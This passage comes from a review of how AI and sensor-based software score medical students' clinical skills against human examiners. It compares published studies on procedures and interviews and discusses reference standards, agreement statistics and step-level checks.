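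Sensors covered only four of the 12 items at Hallym, and someone still had to decide what counted as adequate. Manikins also differ in what they report and how they measure it. The one used in *Relationship Between Body Mass Index and Chest Compression Quality* showed only a green or red light for each measure, so it could not distinguish a narrow failure from a serious one.

### Live examiners, video, panels and sensors

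There is no sensor for most clinical skills. For example, an ordinary manikin doesn't record whether a glove stayed sterile or an explanation made sense to the patient. The reference standard therefore has to come from human observers, and the school can choose how they watch the students.

A live examiner sees each performance only once, and nobody can check the marks later for misunderstandings. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Applying a video recording, video-based rating method in OSCEs*, compared live and video marking in part of China's medical licensing examination. At the practical skills station, the average mark was 12.49 live and 13.55 from video. The researchers think the live examiner had misunderstood the criteria for sterile technique and deducted marks repeatedly. Software that applied the criteria correctly would have seemed too lenient when compared with that examiner.

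Average marks from live and video scoring are often close. When Keele examiners used video to rescore performances they had marked live, the average difference was 0.16 points out of 27. Bouzid and colleagues also found no systematic difference in Paris, but their online stations tested no practical procedures, and fine hand movements are harder to score from video.

*Assessors' Engagement with Video-Recorded Performance Assessments in Nursing* (Scully, Lysaght and colleagues, Dublin City University) had twelve nursing assessors watch the same four recordings of students measuring blood pressure or inserting a feeding tube through the nose, and describe their thinking aloud. Ten of them valued being able to pause and rewind. They admitted that in live examinations they sometimes had to guess whether a student had done something.

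The same assessors could not always see what they needed to. To measure blood pressure, a student has to find the brachial artery in the arm, and the assessors disagreed widely about whether one student had found it. When they could not see a step, some gave the mark and others withheld it. Some also let students make up for a poor view by describing what they were doing. Scully and colleagues collected no scores, so they can't say how much these habits changed the results. If a reference standard contains such guesses, software will score higher in the comparison when it guesses the same way.

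If several examiners mark independently, they will expose disagreements of this kind, and a panel can then settle some of them. In the Chinese system, two examiners score each recording and a chief examiner reviews large differences. A panel is good at deciding how the marking form applies to an unusual case, but it can't assess anything the camera missed.

| Reference standard | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
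|---|---|---|
| One live examiner | Whether the software would change the school's present results | Which of the two is right when they differ |
| Several examiners scoring video separately | Whether the software differs from examiners more than they differ from each other | Hidden steps, and mistakes that examiners share |
| Panel that reviews disagreements | Disputed steps that the recording shows clearly | Hidden steps, and questions on which experts reasonably differ |
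| Sensor or event log | Physical measurements, or whether an action took place | Communication, judgement and most sterile technique |
| Staged recording of a known error | Whether the software detects that error | How often real trainees make it, and how it looks when they do |

### Building a reference set

A reference set is a collection of recordings whose marks the school has good reason to trust. The procedure below suits a practical station such as catheterisation.

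1. Choose a reference standard for each item separately. A sensor might settle compression depth, while a panel settles whether the trainee gained consent. If no available method can settle an item, leave it out of the comparison and have an examiner mark it live.
2. Film a few performances and ask experienced examiners whether they can judge every item from the recordings. If the trainee's shoulder hides the catheter, move the camera or add a second one before collecting more. Fu and colleagues used six cameras, and their examiners could judge 99.4% of the scoring points.
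3. Collect recordings from the school's own rooms, with plenty of borderline performances. Add staged recordings of dangerous errors that real trainees seldom make, and analyse these separately. Keep the recordings that the developer uses to adjust the software apart from those in the test.
4. Ask at least three examiners to score every recording, or a large shared sample, without seeing the software's marks or one another's. Recruit them from different examiner groups, and from another school if possible. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* warns that examiners at different sites may have different standards, for example because local practice varies.
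5. Let the examiners replay the recordings, but give each of them a different random order and keep the sessions short, so that drift doesn't fall on the same trainees. Offer "cannot tell" as a mark, so that nobody has to guess about an artery that the camera didn't show.
6. Save these independent marks before any discussion, because the school needs them to estimate how much examiners vary. Then have a panel review every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, since examiners can share a mistake. Panel members should point to the moment in the recording that supports their decision. If they still disagree about a matter of judgement, record the split.
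7. Compare the software with the reference marks, then compare each examiner with them in the same way. When testing an examiner, use reference marks that she did not help to set. Otherwise she is partly agreeing with herself, and the software will look worse by comparison.
8. Count the software's first result for every recording, including crashes and obvious mistakes, and report any reruns separately.

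The school should keep the final set of recordings private. Once a developer has adjusted its software to them, a good score on them no longer shows how well the software will do with next year's trainees.

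## What comparisons with examiners have found, skill by skill

Few published comparisons used a reference set as careful as this. In most, one to three examiners scored each trainee, and researchers compared the software's marks with the examiners'. The samples are small, from five to about a hundred trainees per skill. The results differ widely, partly because some skills are harder to score and partly because the studies differed in how much their trainees varied and how their examiners marked.

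### Injection, knots, life support and catheterisation

*Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?*, from a state university in Turkey, covers the most procedures of any comparison. Tekin and colleagues filmed 196 medical students at an end-of-year OSCE in June 2024. Of these, 43 gave an intramuscular injection, 58 tied a square knot, 47 performed basic life support and 48 catheterised a manikin. An examiner in the room gave the mark that counted towards the student's grade. Two specialist physicians, one of whom had taught the students that year, later scored the videos. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 scored the same videos.

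The researchers gave the models little guidance. They sent the marking form and a scale on which 2 meant a step was done fully and on time, 1 meant it was hesitant or incomplete, and 0 meant it was missing. For each later student, they sent only the next video and a short message with the student's name. They seem to have stayed in the same conversation. If so, a model's marks for one student could have influenced its marks for the next.

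The table gives the average total from each scorer, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Skill (maximum score) | First video examiner | Second video examiner | Live examiner | GPT-4o | Gemini Flash 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection (30) | 24.3 (3.2) | 25.6 (3.4) | 25.9 (2.7) | 29.0 (1.3) | 27.4 (4.1) |
| Square knot (18) | 10.6 (5.8) | 8.3 (7.0) | 12.5 (5.9) | 17.1 (0.9) | 15.0 (3.4) |
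| Basic life support (20) | 15.2 (2.6) | 18.7 (1.0) | 15.5 (2.9) | 17.8 (0.9) | 16.3 (3.2) |
| Catheterisation (30) | 22.3 (4.2) | 29.6 (1.1) | 29.2 (1.8) | 27.7 (1.8) | 25.7 (3.9) |

Tekin and colleagues found that the models consistently marked higher than the human examiners in injection and knot tying. In basic life support, the difference between the human and AI averages was small and not significant (p = 0.107). In catheterisation, the models together averaged slightly less than the examiners, 26.7 against 27.0. Tekin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models consistently marked higher across all four skills.

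Even that near-match is partly a coincidence of averaging, because the two physicians who watched the catheterisation videos were more than seven points apart. GPT-4o scored the students 5.4 points higher than the first physician did and 1.9 points lower than the second. The researchers used the average of the three human scores as their "gold standard", but when examiners disagree this much, the average may not match any examiner's judgement of the students.

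Knot tying produced the largest bias. On an 18-point form, GPT-4o averaged 6.7 points above the human examiners and Gemini 4.6 points above. GPT-4o also gave all 58 students full marks for checking that the knot was tight, while the human averages for that step ranged from 0.74 to 0.95 out of 2. Tekin and colleagues suggest that the models' higher and more uniform scores show potential for standardisation. But if almost everyone gets about 17 out of 18, a school can't use the scores to identify who needs more practice.

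The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each step, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It ranged from −0.01 to 0.44 across the injection steps, 0.09 to 0.35 for knots, 0.02 to 0.29 for life support and 0.00 to 0.34 for catheterisation. These figures cover all five scorers at once, so they don't separate disagreement between humans and models from disagreement among the humans. Some are also low for the reason behind the kappa paradox. For example, every scorer's average for inserting the needle at a right angle was between 1.88 and 1.98 out of 2, yet alpha was −0.007.

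The results for individual catheterisation steps need extra care because the published table includes two lines from the injection form, which seem to have pushed the other labels out of place. The researchers' description of the best and worst steps fits the numbers only when those two lines are removed. With the labels realigned, the first video examiner gave students an average of 0.83 out of 2 for lowering the penis so that the catheter could follow the urethra. The other two examiners gave 1.98 and 2.00, so a model could not have agreed with all three.

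### Intubation, history taking and resuscitation in Nanjing

Wang and Wang studied student volunteers from nine universities and 40 hospitals who competed in November 2024 and April 2025. The software and the two clinicians scored each student out of 100 against the same criteria. Each skill had its own system. For endotracheal intubation, in which the student passes a breathing tube through the mouth or nose into the windpipe, the software used data from inductance, pressure and motion sensors. For history taking, the student interviewed a virtual patient and the software worked from a transcript. For resuscitation, the manikin measured compressions and breaths, while a two-legged robot filmed the student so that software could calculate their elbow angle.

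Wang and Wang call the agreement excellent for intubation, moderate for history taking and poor for resuscitation. The limits of agreement in the last column below, calculated from their published averages and spreads, give a different impression.

| Skill | Students | ICC | Spread (SD) of clinicians' scores | Software minus clinicians, average | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intubation | 24 | 0.92 | 17.5 | +1.3 | −15.7 to +18.3 |
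| History taking | 22 | 0.40 | 7.8 | −8.2 | −25.6 to +9.2 |
| Resuscitation | 11 | 0.20 | 5.7 | −3.8 | −16.0 to +8.5 |

Resuscitation has the lowest ICC but the narrowest limits of agreement, because its students' scores varied much less. The higher ICC for intubation means that the software separated good intubators from bad ones, not that it judged intubation more accurately. The clinicians could still have given a student near the pass mark a very different result. The resuscitation figures are also very uncertain because they come from only 11 students.

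The history-taking figure, an ICC of 0.40, combines two years. Wang and Wang report that the software did better in 2025, after further training, so the combined figure may not describe either version well.

These results leave out three students: the two history takers with incomplete transcripts and the resuscitation student with bent elbows, whom the software gave no credit for compressions. Wang and Wang treated any gap of more than 30 points as an outlier, and three senior professors reviewed the cases and approved their removal.

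According to Wang and Wang, removing the outliers did not change the core findings, but it did make the errors look smaller. With the resuscitation student included alongside the other 11, the standard deviation of the differences rises from about 6 points to 13, and the software's score could plausibly lie anywhere from 33 points below the clinicians' to 18 above. Three of the 60 students were excluded, and a school could not leave them out of an examination. Better microphones might have prevented the two speech failures, but in the resuscitation case teachers have to decide how many marks to deduct for a bent elbow. The manikin's depth sensor could have helped them, since compression depth matters more to a patient than the shape of the rescuer's arms.

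The clinicians agreed with each other almost perfectly, with ICCs of 0.97 for history taking, 0.99 for intubation and 0.98 for resuscitation. Wang and Wang take this as evidence that the clinicians' scores are reliable. But the resuscitation scores varied so little that an ICC of 0.98 implies two people judging by eye typically finished about one point apart out of 100. The two urology nurses in Copenhagen reached only 0.86. The Nanjing clinicians had calibration training for the competition, which may explain some of the agreement. They may also have discussed their marks or seen each other's. Wang and Wang say the clinicians and the software scored independently, but they do not say what stopped the two clinicians from conferring. If they did confer, the school has only one opinion to compare with the software.

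Sensors probably account for part of the intubation result. Wang and Wang note that the system scored how deep the tube went, while the clinicians could only estimate it by watching. The ICC of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that a camera alone could score intubation. Sensors don't guarantee agreement, though, because the resuscitation manikin also had them and agreement there was lower. Wang and Wang attribute the difference to intubation being the most standardised of the three skills. That explanation is weak, since resuscitation has numerical targets for rate and depth and leaves no more to interpretation.

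The agreement belongs under scoring in Kane's framework because both scores come from one simulated performance. Wang and Wang put it under extrapolation. This mistake matters because they propose using the software to help decide when students may move from simulation to real clinical settings. To support that use, they would need to follow the students into those settings.

### Other procedures

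An older study applied the same framework more cautiously. Johnsson, Søndergaard and colleagues, in *Validity evidence supporting clinical skills assessment by artificial intelligence* (2024), tested a purpose-built system on 22 novices, 12 intermediates and 11 experts performing simulated chorionic villus sampling, in which a doctor takes a small piece of placenta to test for genetic conditions. The system produced one score from video features, motion tracking and eye movements, while trained clinicians scored the videos with an instrument based on international consensus.

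Johnsson and colleagues found some evidence for all four of Kane's inferences, for both the software and the clinicians. The validity argument was weaker for the software because its score left out parts of the skill, it was hard to explain how it reached a score, and it might not work on other data. Some of the evidence came from comparing experts with novices, which is a weak kind of evidence.

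A simulator's automatic score can also measure a different skill from the one teachers care about. In *Gathering validity evidence for a simulation based test*, scores from a simulator for otoscopy (examining the ear with a lighted instrument) had a correlation of only 0.20 with manual ratings of technique. The researchers concluded that the simulator mainly reflected cognitive skills, and they thought manual assessment was still necessary. The correlation is imprecise, though, because its p value of 0.601 implies only about nine pairs of scores.

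General models have also scored photographs of finished work. Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, asked five eye-surgery residents to close a 10 cm wound in pig tissue within ten minutes, before and after a course. The models gave repeatable ratings but did not detect the improvement from training. Five residents are too few for a firm estimate, but the result is a warning for formative use, where scores need to rise when a student improves. A photograph of the finished wound also does not show how the resident handled the needle and tissue.

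Jiang and colleagues tested a purpose-built system at Ruijin Hospital that used a sensor under the manikin's chest, and the ICC between its scores and the examiners' was 0.87. By contrast, when Park and colleagues had GPT-4o assess videos, it could barely distinguish good chest recoil from bad.

### History taking and communication

Interviews are easier to score than procedures because they can be transcribed, provided that the words contain most of what an examiner needs. *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts* tested this condition with human scorers. Faculty rated 40 real appointments in which dental students had to guide a child patient's behaviour. Transcript and video scores agreed well (ICC 0.83), and video scores barely changed when the researchers removed the non-verbal items, so a scorer loses little by reading the conversation,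 at least for this task. Rating a transcript took 12 minutes on average, while the videos averaged 73 minutes in length.

Language models have had more mixed results. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten recorded encounters: four histories, three conversations about changing habits and three dental consultations. Experts at the University of Connecticut had agreed on 174 scores using the Master Interview Rating Scale, which has 28 items marked from 1 to 5. The models scored the 26 items that can be judged from a transcript.

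The models matched the expert score exactly 27% to 44% of the time and came within one point 67% to 87% of the time. The second range is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a program that always answered 4 would be within one point whenever the experts gave 3, 4 or 5. When the researchers reduced the scale to two bands, 1–2 and 3–5, the models put 75% to 88% of the scores in the right band. Geathers and colleagues conclude that the models are good at identifying students who need support, but to show that, they would need to report how many of the low scores the models put in the lower band.

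In the benchmark, all four models struggled with "minimizes jargon" and "achieves shared plan", and did well with "clarifies and verifies" and "uses encouragement". The researchers think concrete behaviours are easier to score than items that need nuanced judgement. Asking a model to list evidence first, or showing it examples, did not improve the average result. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored the two items that depend on pace and body language from the videos, and its scores disagreed systematically with the experts' (alpha −0.47). The camera often showed only one speaker at a time, so a person might have struggled too.

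Yokose and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with physicians at a Japanese medical school. Eleven students interviewed and examined a simulated patient with abdominal pain, then wrote notes. Pairs of physicians scored the students from the video and notes and settled their disagreements, while ChatGPT-4 scored them from only the transcript and notes. The ICC was 0.36 for history taking and close to zero for the other five areas and the total. With so few students, the 95% interval for history taking runs from −0.32 to 0.78, or from no agreement to good agreement.

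ChatGPT-4 was also generous, with a median total of 30 out of 36 against the physicians' 24. Yokose and colleagues attribute this partly to the model not having the video. The missing video may explain the marks for physical examination, which the model scored without seeing. It can't easily explain the marks for the written notes, because the model and the physicians had read the same text, yet the model's median was 6 and the physicians' was 4.

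*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study in Beijing, scored information gathering and communication separately. In it, 92 medical students each spoke to a virtual patient for up to 15 minutes. Each student was scored by one of ten faculty members and by DeepSeek-V3, whose prompt the researchers had refined on 45 records from the previous year. Information gathering, which had about 40 checklist items, and communication were each worth 50 of the 100 points. The ICC between faculty and model scores was 0.54 for information gathering and 0.29 for communication.

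The weak result for communication is partly due to how the examiners marked. Differences in strictness between faculty members accounted for 52% of the otherwise unexplained variation in their communication marks, compared with 23% for information. Most students also got 47 to 49 points out of 50 for communication, and one faculty member gave nearly every student 49. Software could not have agreed closely with marks that hardly distinguished one student from another. Gao and colleagues estimate that the ICC for total scores, 0.51, would be about 0.72 in a group with a normal spread of ability.

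By their own figures, the model was relatively harsh on weaker students, although they report that it was relatively generous. The faculty score minus the AI score shrinks as the average score rises. The AI's lowest total was 77, while the lowest faculty total was 84. The direction matters to a school using the software to find students who need help, because a harsh model sends some students to unnecessary practice and a lenient one misses students who need it.

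In *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (2026), seven people, from medical students to attending physicians, interviewed an AI patient with leg weakness. Two newer models, GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, scored each transcript five times, and five physicians scored it once each. The reported correlations between the models' and the physicians' average scores are 0.90 for GPT-o1 Pro and 0.87 for GPT-5 Pro, with narrow confidence intervals. The width of those intervals suggests they were calculated from the 25 items on the scoring form instead of the seven participants. Recalculated from each participant's published average, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.83, and the 95% interval for GPT-5 Pro is about 0.2 to 0.97.

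The five physicians agreed poorly with one another. The ICC was 0.38 for a single physician and 0.75 for the average of all five. An examination with one examiner per interview would therefore have been less reliable than the average used to judge the models, and a model could match that average better than an individual physician does. A sample of seven people is too small to establish that it would.

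GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro did worse in *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, published in July 2026. They scored transcripts of Japanese medical interviews once each, without examples or calibration, and both gave lower marks than the educators had agreed on. The researchers advise against using either model as the only examiner under those conditions.

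The strongest agreement in this group comes from South Korea, where 60 senior medical students used a platform called CPX-MATE during an emergency medicine placement. *Development and Prospective Validation of CPX-MATE* describes software that transcribes a 12-minute encounter and uses GPT-5 to mark 45 checklist items yes or no. Agreement (AC1) was 0.916 with the professor who marked live and the same with a resident who marked from video. Each session cost $0.17.

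A cheap tool that agrees this well with two people deserves attention, especially for practice. But AC1 can be high even when a tool misses errors, so a school would also want to know how many omitted questions the software caught. The checklist also covers physical examination, which the software scores from sound alone, with no evidence of technique.

### Whether speech is easier to score than hand skills

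Tekin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the models' scores were closer to the examiners' for visible actions than for speech. The clearest example is the injection step in which students say how they would protect the patient's privacy. The human examiners gave an average of 0.62 out of 2, while the two models averaged 1.91 and 1.86, so the models credited most students with words that the examiners had not heard. The researchers told the models to consider verbal cues but did not report checking that either model had processed the sound.

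The visual steps that the models scored accurately were mostly ones that almost everyone performed correctly, which makes agreement easy. The largest errors were in knot tying, which doesn't require students to speak. These results therefore don't show that vision is the models' strength.

Across the studies, the more important difference is whether the software's input directly recorded what it had to score. Software has sometimes agreed closely with examiners when given such input, such as a transcript showing whether a student asked about allergies or sensor data on how far a chest moved. It has done worse when it had to infer technique from ordinary video, or empathy and clarity from a transcript. This suggests that what students say is easier to score than their hand movements on video, though how they say it may be no easier. The evidence is indirect because the studies used different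 trainees, examiners and statistics. An AC1 of 0.92, for example, can't be ranked against an ICC of 0.54.

The evidence on hand skills is also old, because the general models that scored procedures from video in these comparisons date from 2024. A school that wants to know whether newer models can judge a knot will have to test them.

### Why some systems mark high and others low

One reason is how the software handles missing evidence. ChatGPT-4 gave fairly good marks for physical examinations it could not see, while the Nanjing software, working from incomplete transcripts, gave two students far too few marks. Generous scoring hides faults in the recording because few students complain about marks they haven't earned, whereas strict scoring produces low scores that someone may investigate.

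The instructions given to the model also affect its scores. Park and colleagues told GPT-4o to mark strictly, and it scored compression depth and recoil more harshly than the instructors did. In Turkey, the same model received only a form and a brief scale, and it scored injections and knots generously. Fixed thresholds can also lower scores, as they did for bent elbows in Nanjing, where the clinicians were free to reward effort.

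The remaining reason is the examiner, because these studies measure a model's generosity only relative to whoever marked alongside it. At the Turkish catheter station, GPT-4o was more generous than one physician and stricter than another. The newer models in Japan marked lower than educators, but GPT-5 Pro came within a point of the physicians' average, so it is too early to say that newer models are stricter.

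Adjusting the software's scores can correct a constant difference from the reference marks, but it can't correct for a model that gives everyone nearly the same mark. A school should therefore compare the spread of the software's scores with that of the reference marks before making any adjustment.

The table lists the comparisons published in enough detail to set side by side. "Higher" and "lower" describe the software's marks relative to the reference standard.

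| Skill | Study and system | Trainees | Reference standard | Agreement | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Tekin and colleagues: GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 1.5 | 43 | Average of one live and two video examiners | Alpha by step, all scorers: −0.01 to 0.44 | Higher, by 3.8 and 2.2 of 30 |
| Square knot | Same | 58 | Same | Alpha 0.09 to 0.35 | Higher, by 6.7 and 4.6 of 18 |
| Basic life support | Same | 47 | Same | Alpha 0.02 to 0.29 | GPT-4o higher by 1.3 of 20, Gemini lower by 0.2 |
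| Catheterisation | Same | 48 | Same | Alpha 0.00 to 0.34 | GPT-4o higher by 0.7 of 30, Gemini lower by 1.3 |
| Basic life support | Jiang and colleagues: purpose-built, with depth sensor | 85 | One live examiner | ICC 0.87 | Lower by 0.4 of 100 |
| Intubation | Wang and Wang: purpose-built, with sensors | 24 | Two live clinicians | ICC 0.92 | Higher by 1.3 of 100 |
| Resuscitation | Same, with sensors and camera | 11 | Same | ICC 0.20 | Lower by 3.8 of 100 |
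| History taking | Same, from transcripts | 22 | Same | ICC 0.40 | Lower by 8.2 of 100 |
| History taking | Yokose and colleagues: ChatGPT-4 | 11 | Pairs of physicians, from video and notes | ICC 0.36 | Same median, 5 of 6 |
| Interview | Geathers and colleagues: four models | 10 recordings | Expert consensus | Exact match 27% to 44% | Not stated |
| Information gathering | Gao and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3 | 92 | One of ten faculty members | ICC 0.54 | Higher by 0.4 of 50 |
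| Communication | Same | 92 | Same | ICC 0.29 | Lower by 1.3 of 50 |
| Interview | *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts*: GPT-o1 Pro, GPT-5 Pro | 7 | Average of five physicians | Correlation 0.92 and 0.83 | Lower by 1.6 and 0.5 of 125 |
| Whole encounter | *Development and Prospective Validation of CPX-MATE*: GPT-5, from sound | 60 | Professor live, resident from video | AC1 0.92 with each | Not stated |

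## Checking individual steps as well as the total

Many comparisons of scoring software rely mainly on total scores, but two totals can match even when the marks for individual steps differ. For example, on a hypothetical catheterisation checklist with eight steps worth one mark each, two scorers could give the same total while crediting different steps.

| Step | Examiner | Software |
|---|---|---|
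| Explains the procedure and gains consent | 1 | 0 |
| Puts on sterile gloves | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans outward from the opening | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps gloves and catheter sterile | 0 | 1 |
| Lowers the penis to follow the urethra | 1 | 1 |
| Waits for urine before inflating the balloon | 0 | 1 |
| Draws the catheter back until the balloon catches | 1 | 1 |
| Hangs the bag below bladder height | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** |

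The scorers agree on only four of the eight steps and on none of the errors. Kappa is −0.33, which is worse than chance. Feedback based on the software's marks would direct the trainee to practise two steps she already does properly and would omit the two errors that could infect or injure a patient. If sterile technique were an essential criterion in an examination, the examiner would fail her but the software would pass her.

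A whole class could be scored this badly without the totals showing it. Suppose a program correctly estimates how many steps each trainee missed, perhaps from how hesitant she looks, but picks the missed steps at random. Its totals would correlate perfectly with the examiner's. If equal numbers of trainees missed none, one, two, three and four of the eight steps, kappa for the individual steps would be only about 0.17.

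A milder case comes from Hallym, where GPT-4o and certified instructors scored members of the public doing CPR. Their average totals were close (9.39 out of 12 for GPT-4o and 9.63 for the instructors marking live), but Park and colleagues' agreement rates for each item imply that they disagreed on about three of the 12 steps per learner. GPT-4o gave fewer marks for chest compressions (2.47 out of 4, against 3.03) and slightly more for the rest of the test, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the total. When the instructors rescored the learners from video two weeks later, they disagreed with their own live marks on about one step per learner.

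The instructors' agreement with their own earlier marks also varied by step. Their live and video marks matched for every learner on checking for a response, but for only 81% of learners on standing clear while the defibrillator analysed the heart rhythm. Two different examiners might agree even less often. A school therefore needs to know how often two examiners agree on a step before it blames the software for disagreeing with one of them.

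### Totals and steps in 200 student examinations

Huang and colleagues assessed the scoring of both individual steps and totals in *SiMing-Bench*, published in April 2026. They collected 233 recordings of medical students at three hospitals and kept the 200 that showed the whole performance clearly. The recordings average just under three minutes, and each covers CPR, the use of a defibrillator, and bag-mask ventilation, in which the student squeezes air into the patient's lungs through a face mask. The hospitals' marking forms divide these procedures into 19, 9 and 5 steps, 33 in all.

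Two physicians scored every step independently, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on the reference marks. Before that discussion, their total scores correlated at 0.871 and their step-level kappa was 0.732. Both had helped refine the marking forms, so examiners who had not might agree less closely.

The researchers gave the same forms to 12 models, most of them from 2025. The commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao-1.6-Vision. The others were two sizes of LLaVA-Video, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni and three medical models (UniMed-VL, MedGemma and MediX-R1). GPT-4o's total scores correlated best with the physicians', at 0.158, but its step-level kappa was zero. GPT-5.2 had the highest step-level kappa, at 0.048.

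Even the 0.158 may be due to chance. With 200 recordings, a model that scored at random would reach that figure about once in 80 attempts. Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, and if their results are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 models scoring at random would reach it is about one in seven.

### What two easier tests rule out

A model might recognise a badly done step but struggle to decide how many marks to take off. The researchers tested this by asking the models only whether each step was correct. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no answers, so 0 means no relationship. GPT-5.2 did best, with an MCC of 0.132. Trouble choosing between grades therefore can't explain most of the failure.

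A model might also fail to find the right moment in a three-minute recording. The researchers cut the recordings by hand into one clip per step and gave the models each clip with that step's wording. The best step-level kappa was still only 0.075, so finding the step wasn't the main problem either.

The clips also produced the clearest case of total scores looking better than step scores. Gemini 3 Pro's totals correlated with the physicians' at 0.331, up from 0.022 on the full recordings, yet its step-level kappa was 0.015. A correlation of 0.331 is still poor, but a developer could present the rise as progress even though the model was no better at identifying mistakes.

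Huang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to track how each action changes what the student should do next. That is plausible, but their tests leave other explanations open. The models had to score from still frames alone, without sound. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 received 50 frames, or about one every 3.4 seconds of an average recording. The models were also told to give no marks for a step they could not confirm. The physicians watched the full videos and none scored the same 50 stills, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from poor judgement and how much from missing evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated every possible cause.

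### Which answer counts as positive

The yes-or-no test also produced figures for precision and recall. These are easy to misquote because both depend on whether "positive" means a correct step or an error, and the paper doesn't say which.

Qwen3-Omni had a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.183 and an MCC of zero. A model gets these scores when it labels every step positive, and its precision then equals the share of steps that really are positive, here 18.3%. "Positive" probably means an error here, so Qwen3-Omni marked every step as wrong. Huang and colleagues instead interpret the result as a tendency to call steps correct, but then the students would have performed only 18% of the steps correctly, which is hard to believe of medical students in an examination. The instructions add to the confusion by using the number 1 for a correct step in the full recordings and for an error in the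 clips.

The description of each model reverses depending on whether "positive" means an error or a correct step. If it means an error, GPT-4o was very lenient, flagging about 8% of steps and missing 93% of the errors. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly 80% of steps and caught 91% of the errors, but about four in five of the steps it flagged were correct. If "positive" means a correct step, GPT-4o was the harsh one. The MCC is the same either way, so the main finding stands.

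### Why GPT-4o looked better at Hallym

At Hallym, GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with the instructors on items such as checking for a response and asking for a defibrillator.

| | Hallym | SiMing-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Members of the public, just after training | Medical students in examinations |
| Form | 12 items, adequate or inadequate | 33 steps with graded marks |
| Instructions | Refined on 20 recordings, asking for a written reason for each mark | One template for every model, asking for marks only |
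| Video | Uploaded to ChatGPT, which probably samples one or two frames a second | 50 still frames |
| Runs | One, with 11 videos run again after failures | One |
| Main statistic for steps | AC1 for each item | Weighted kappa across all steps |

The choice of statistic probably explains more of the difference between the studies than anything else in the table. Nobody reported GPT-4o's AC1 on the SiMing recordings, but it can be calculated from the published figures for the yes-or-no test. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on about 76% of steps, which gives an AC1 of about 0.69, or "substantial" on the usual verbal scale. It did no worse there than at Hallym, where it agreed with the live instructors on 74% of marks and its AC1 averaged 0.58 across the items. Most of the marks in both studies are passes, so neither AC1 shows much about how well GPT-4o marks students' errors.

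For calling the emergency number, GPT-4o and the live instructors agreed on 81.8% of learners, with an AC1 of 0.77. These figures imply that about 88% of the marks were passes. If both scorers passed similar numbers of learners, kappa would be only about 0.13. The "near-perfect" label comes from an AC1 of 0.85, which covers all three sets of marks, including the instructors' second set from two weeks later, which closely matched their first.

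The other differences probably matter too. Park and colleagues adjusted their instructions until GPT-4o applied the form consistently. Asking for a reason also lets a model work through the evidence before settling on a mark, whereas Huang and colleagues allowed only marks. ChatGPT probably also saw three to seven times as many frames per second. The higher frame rate would help it detect a brief action, such as pressing the defibrillator's power button, but is still too low for counting compressions.

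Even a crude scorer can put trainees in roughly the right order when their abilities differ as much as the Hallym learners' did. Those learners' totals had a standard deviation of about 2 points out of 12, and 44% of them had never had CPR training. Huang and colleagues do not report the spread of their students' totals, but it was wide enough for two physicians to rank the students in much the same way, so a narrow spread can't explain the models' failure.

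The two studies' results agree on the items that depend on technique. GPT-4o's AC1 with the live Hallym instructors was 0.07 for compression depth and 0.03 for chest recoil. Scoring the same recordings under both arrangements would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the instructions and how much from the frames.

### Explanations that sound right

Software often gives a reason with each mark, but a competition run by much of the same group suggests that it is unsafe for a school to judge the mark by that reason. *Overview of the ClinicalSkillQA 2026 Shared Task* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven teams tried to put 200 sets of four or six shuffled frames from the SiMing recordings back in order and explain the order they chose. The organisers scored each explanation with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close two texts are in meaning.

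The best system put 63% of the sets in exactly the right order. The worst did so for 3%, and it ordered neighbouring frames correctly 51% of the time, about as often as random shuffling would. The worst system's explanations still scored 0.74 for similarity to the reference explanations, compared with 0.79 for the best system. The second-best system at ordering had the lowest explanation score, 0.55. Across the seven teams, the correlation between exact ordering and explanation score is only about 0.15.

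One reason is that any fluent account of a resuscitation mentions checking the patient, compressing the chest and attaching the pads. Another may be the wording of the references, which Gemini 3 Pro drafted and GPT-5.2 revised before two physicians checked and corrected them. A system could therefore score well partly by writing like those models.

Even the 63% needs careful reading, because the winning team gave its model the rules of basic life support and had it check the order of steps against them. This makes sense in a competition, since most students do most things in the standard order. In an examination, though, a program that assumes the standard order may miss a student who attached the pads before checking for a response. Another team's results improved when it gave the image files random names, because their alphabetical order had influenced the model.

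A simple way to detect this kind of guessing is to withhold the video. *ReXSonoVQA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, with 514 questions about clips of ultrasound examinations. On questions about troubleshooting, the models did little better with the video than with the text alone. A school can run a similar check by sending its software the marking form with a blank recording, or one of an empty room, since any marks the software awards would be guesses.

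### Ratings with no steps

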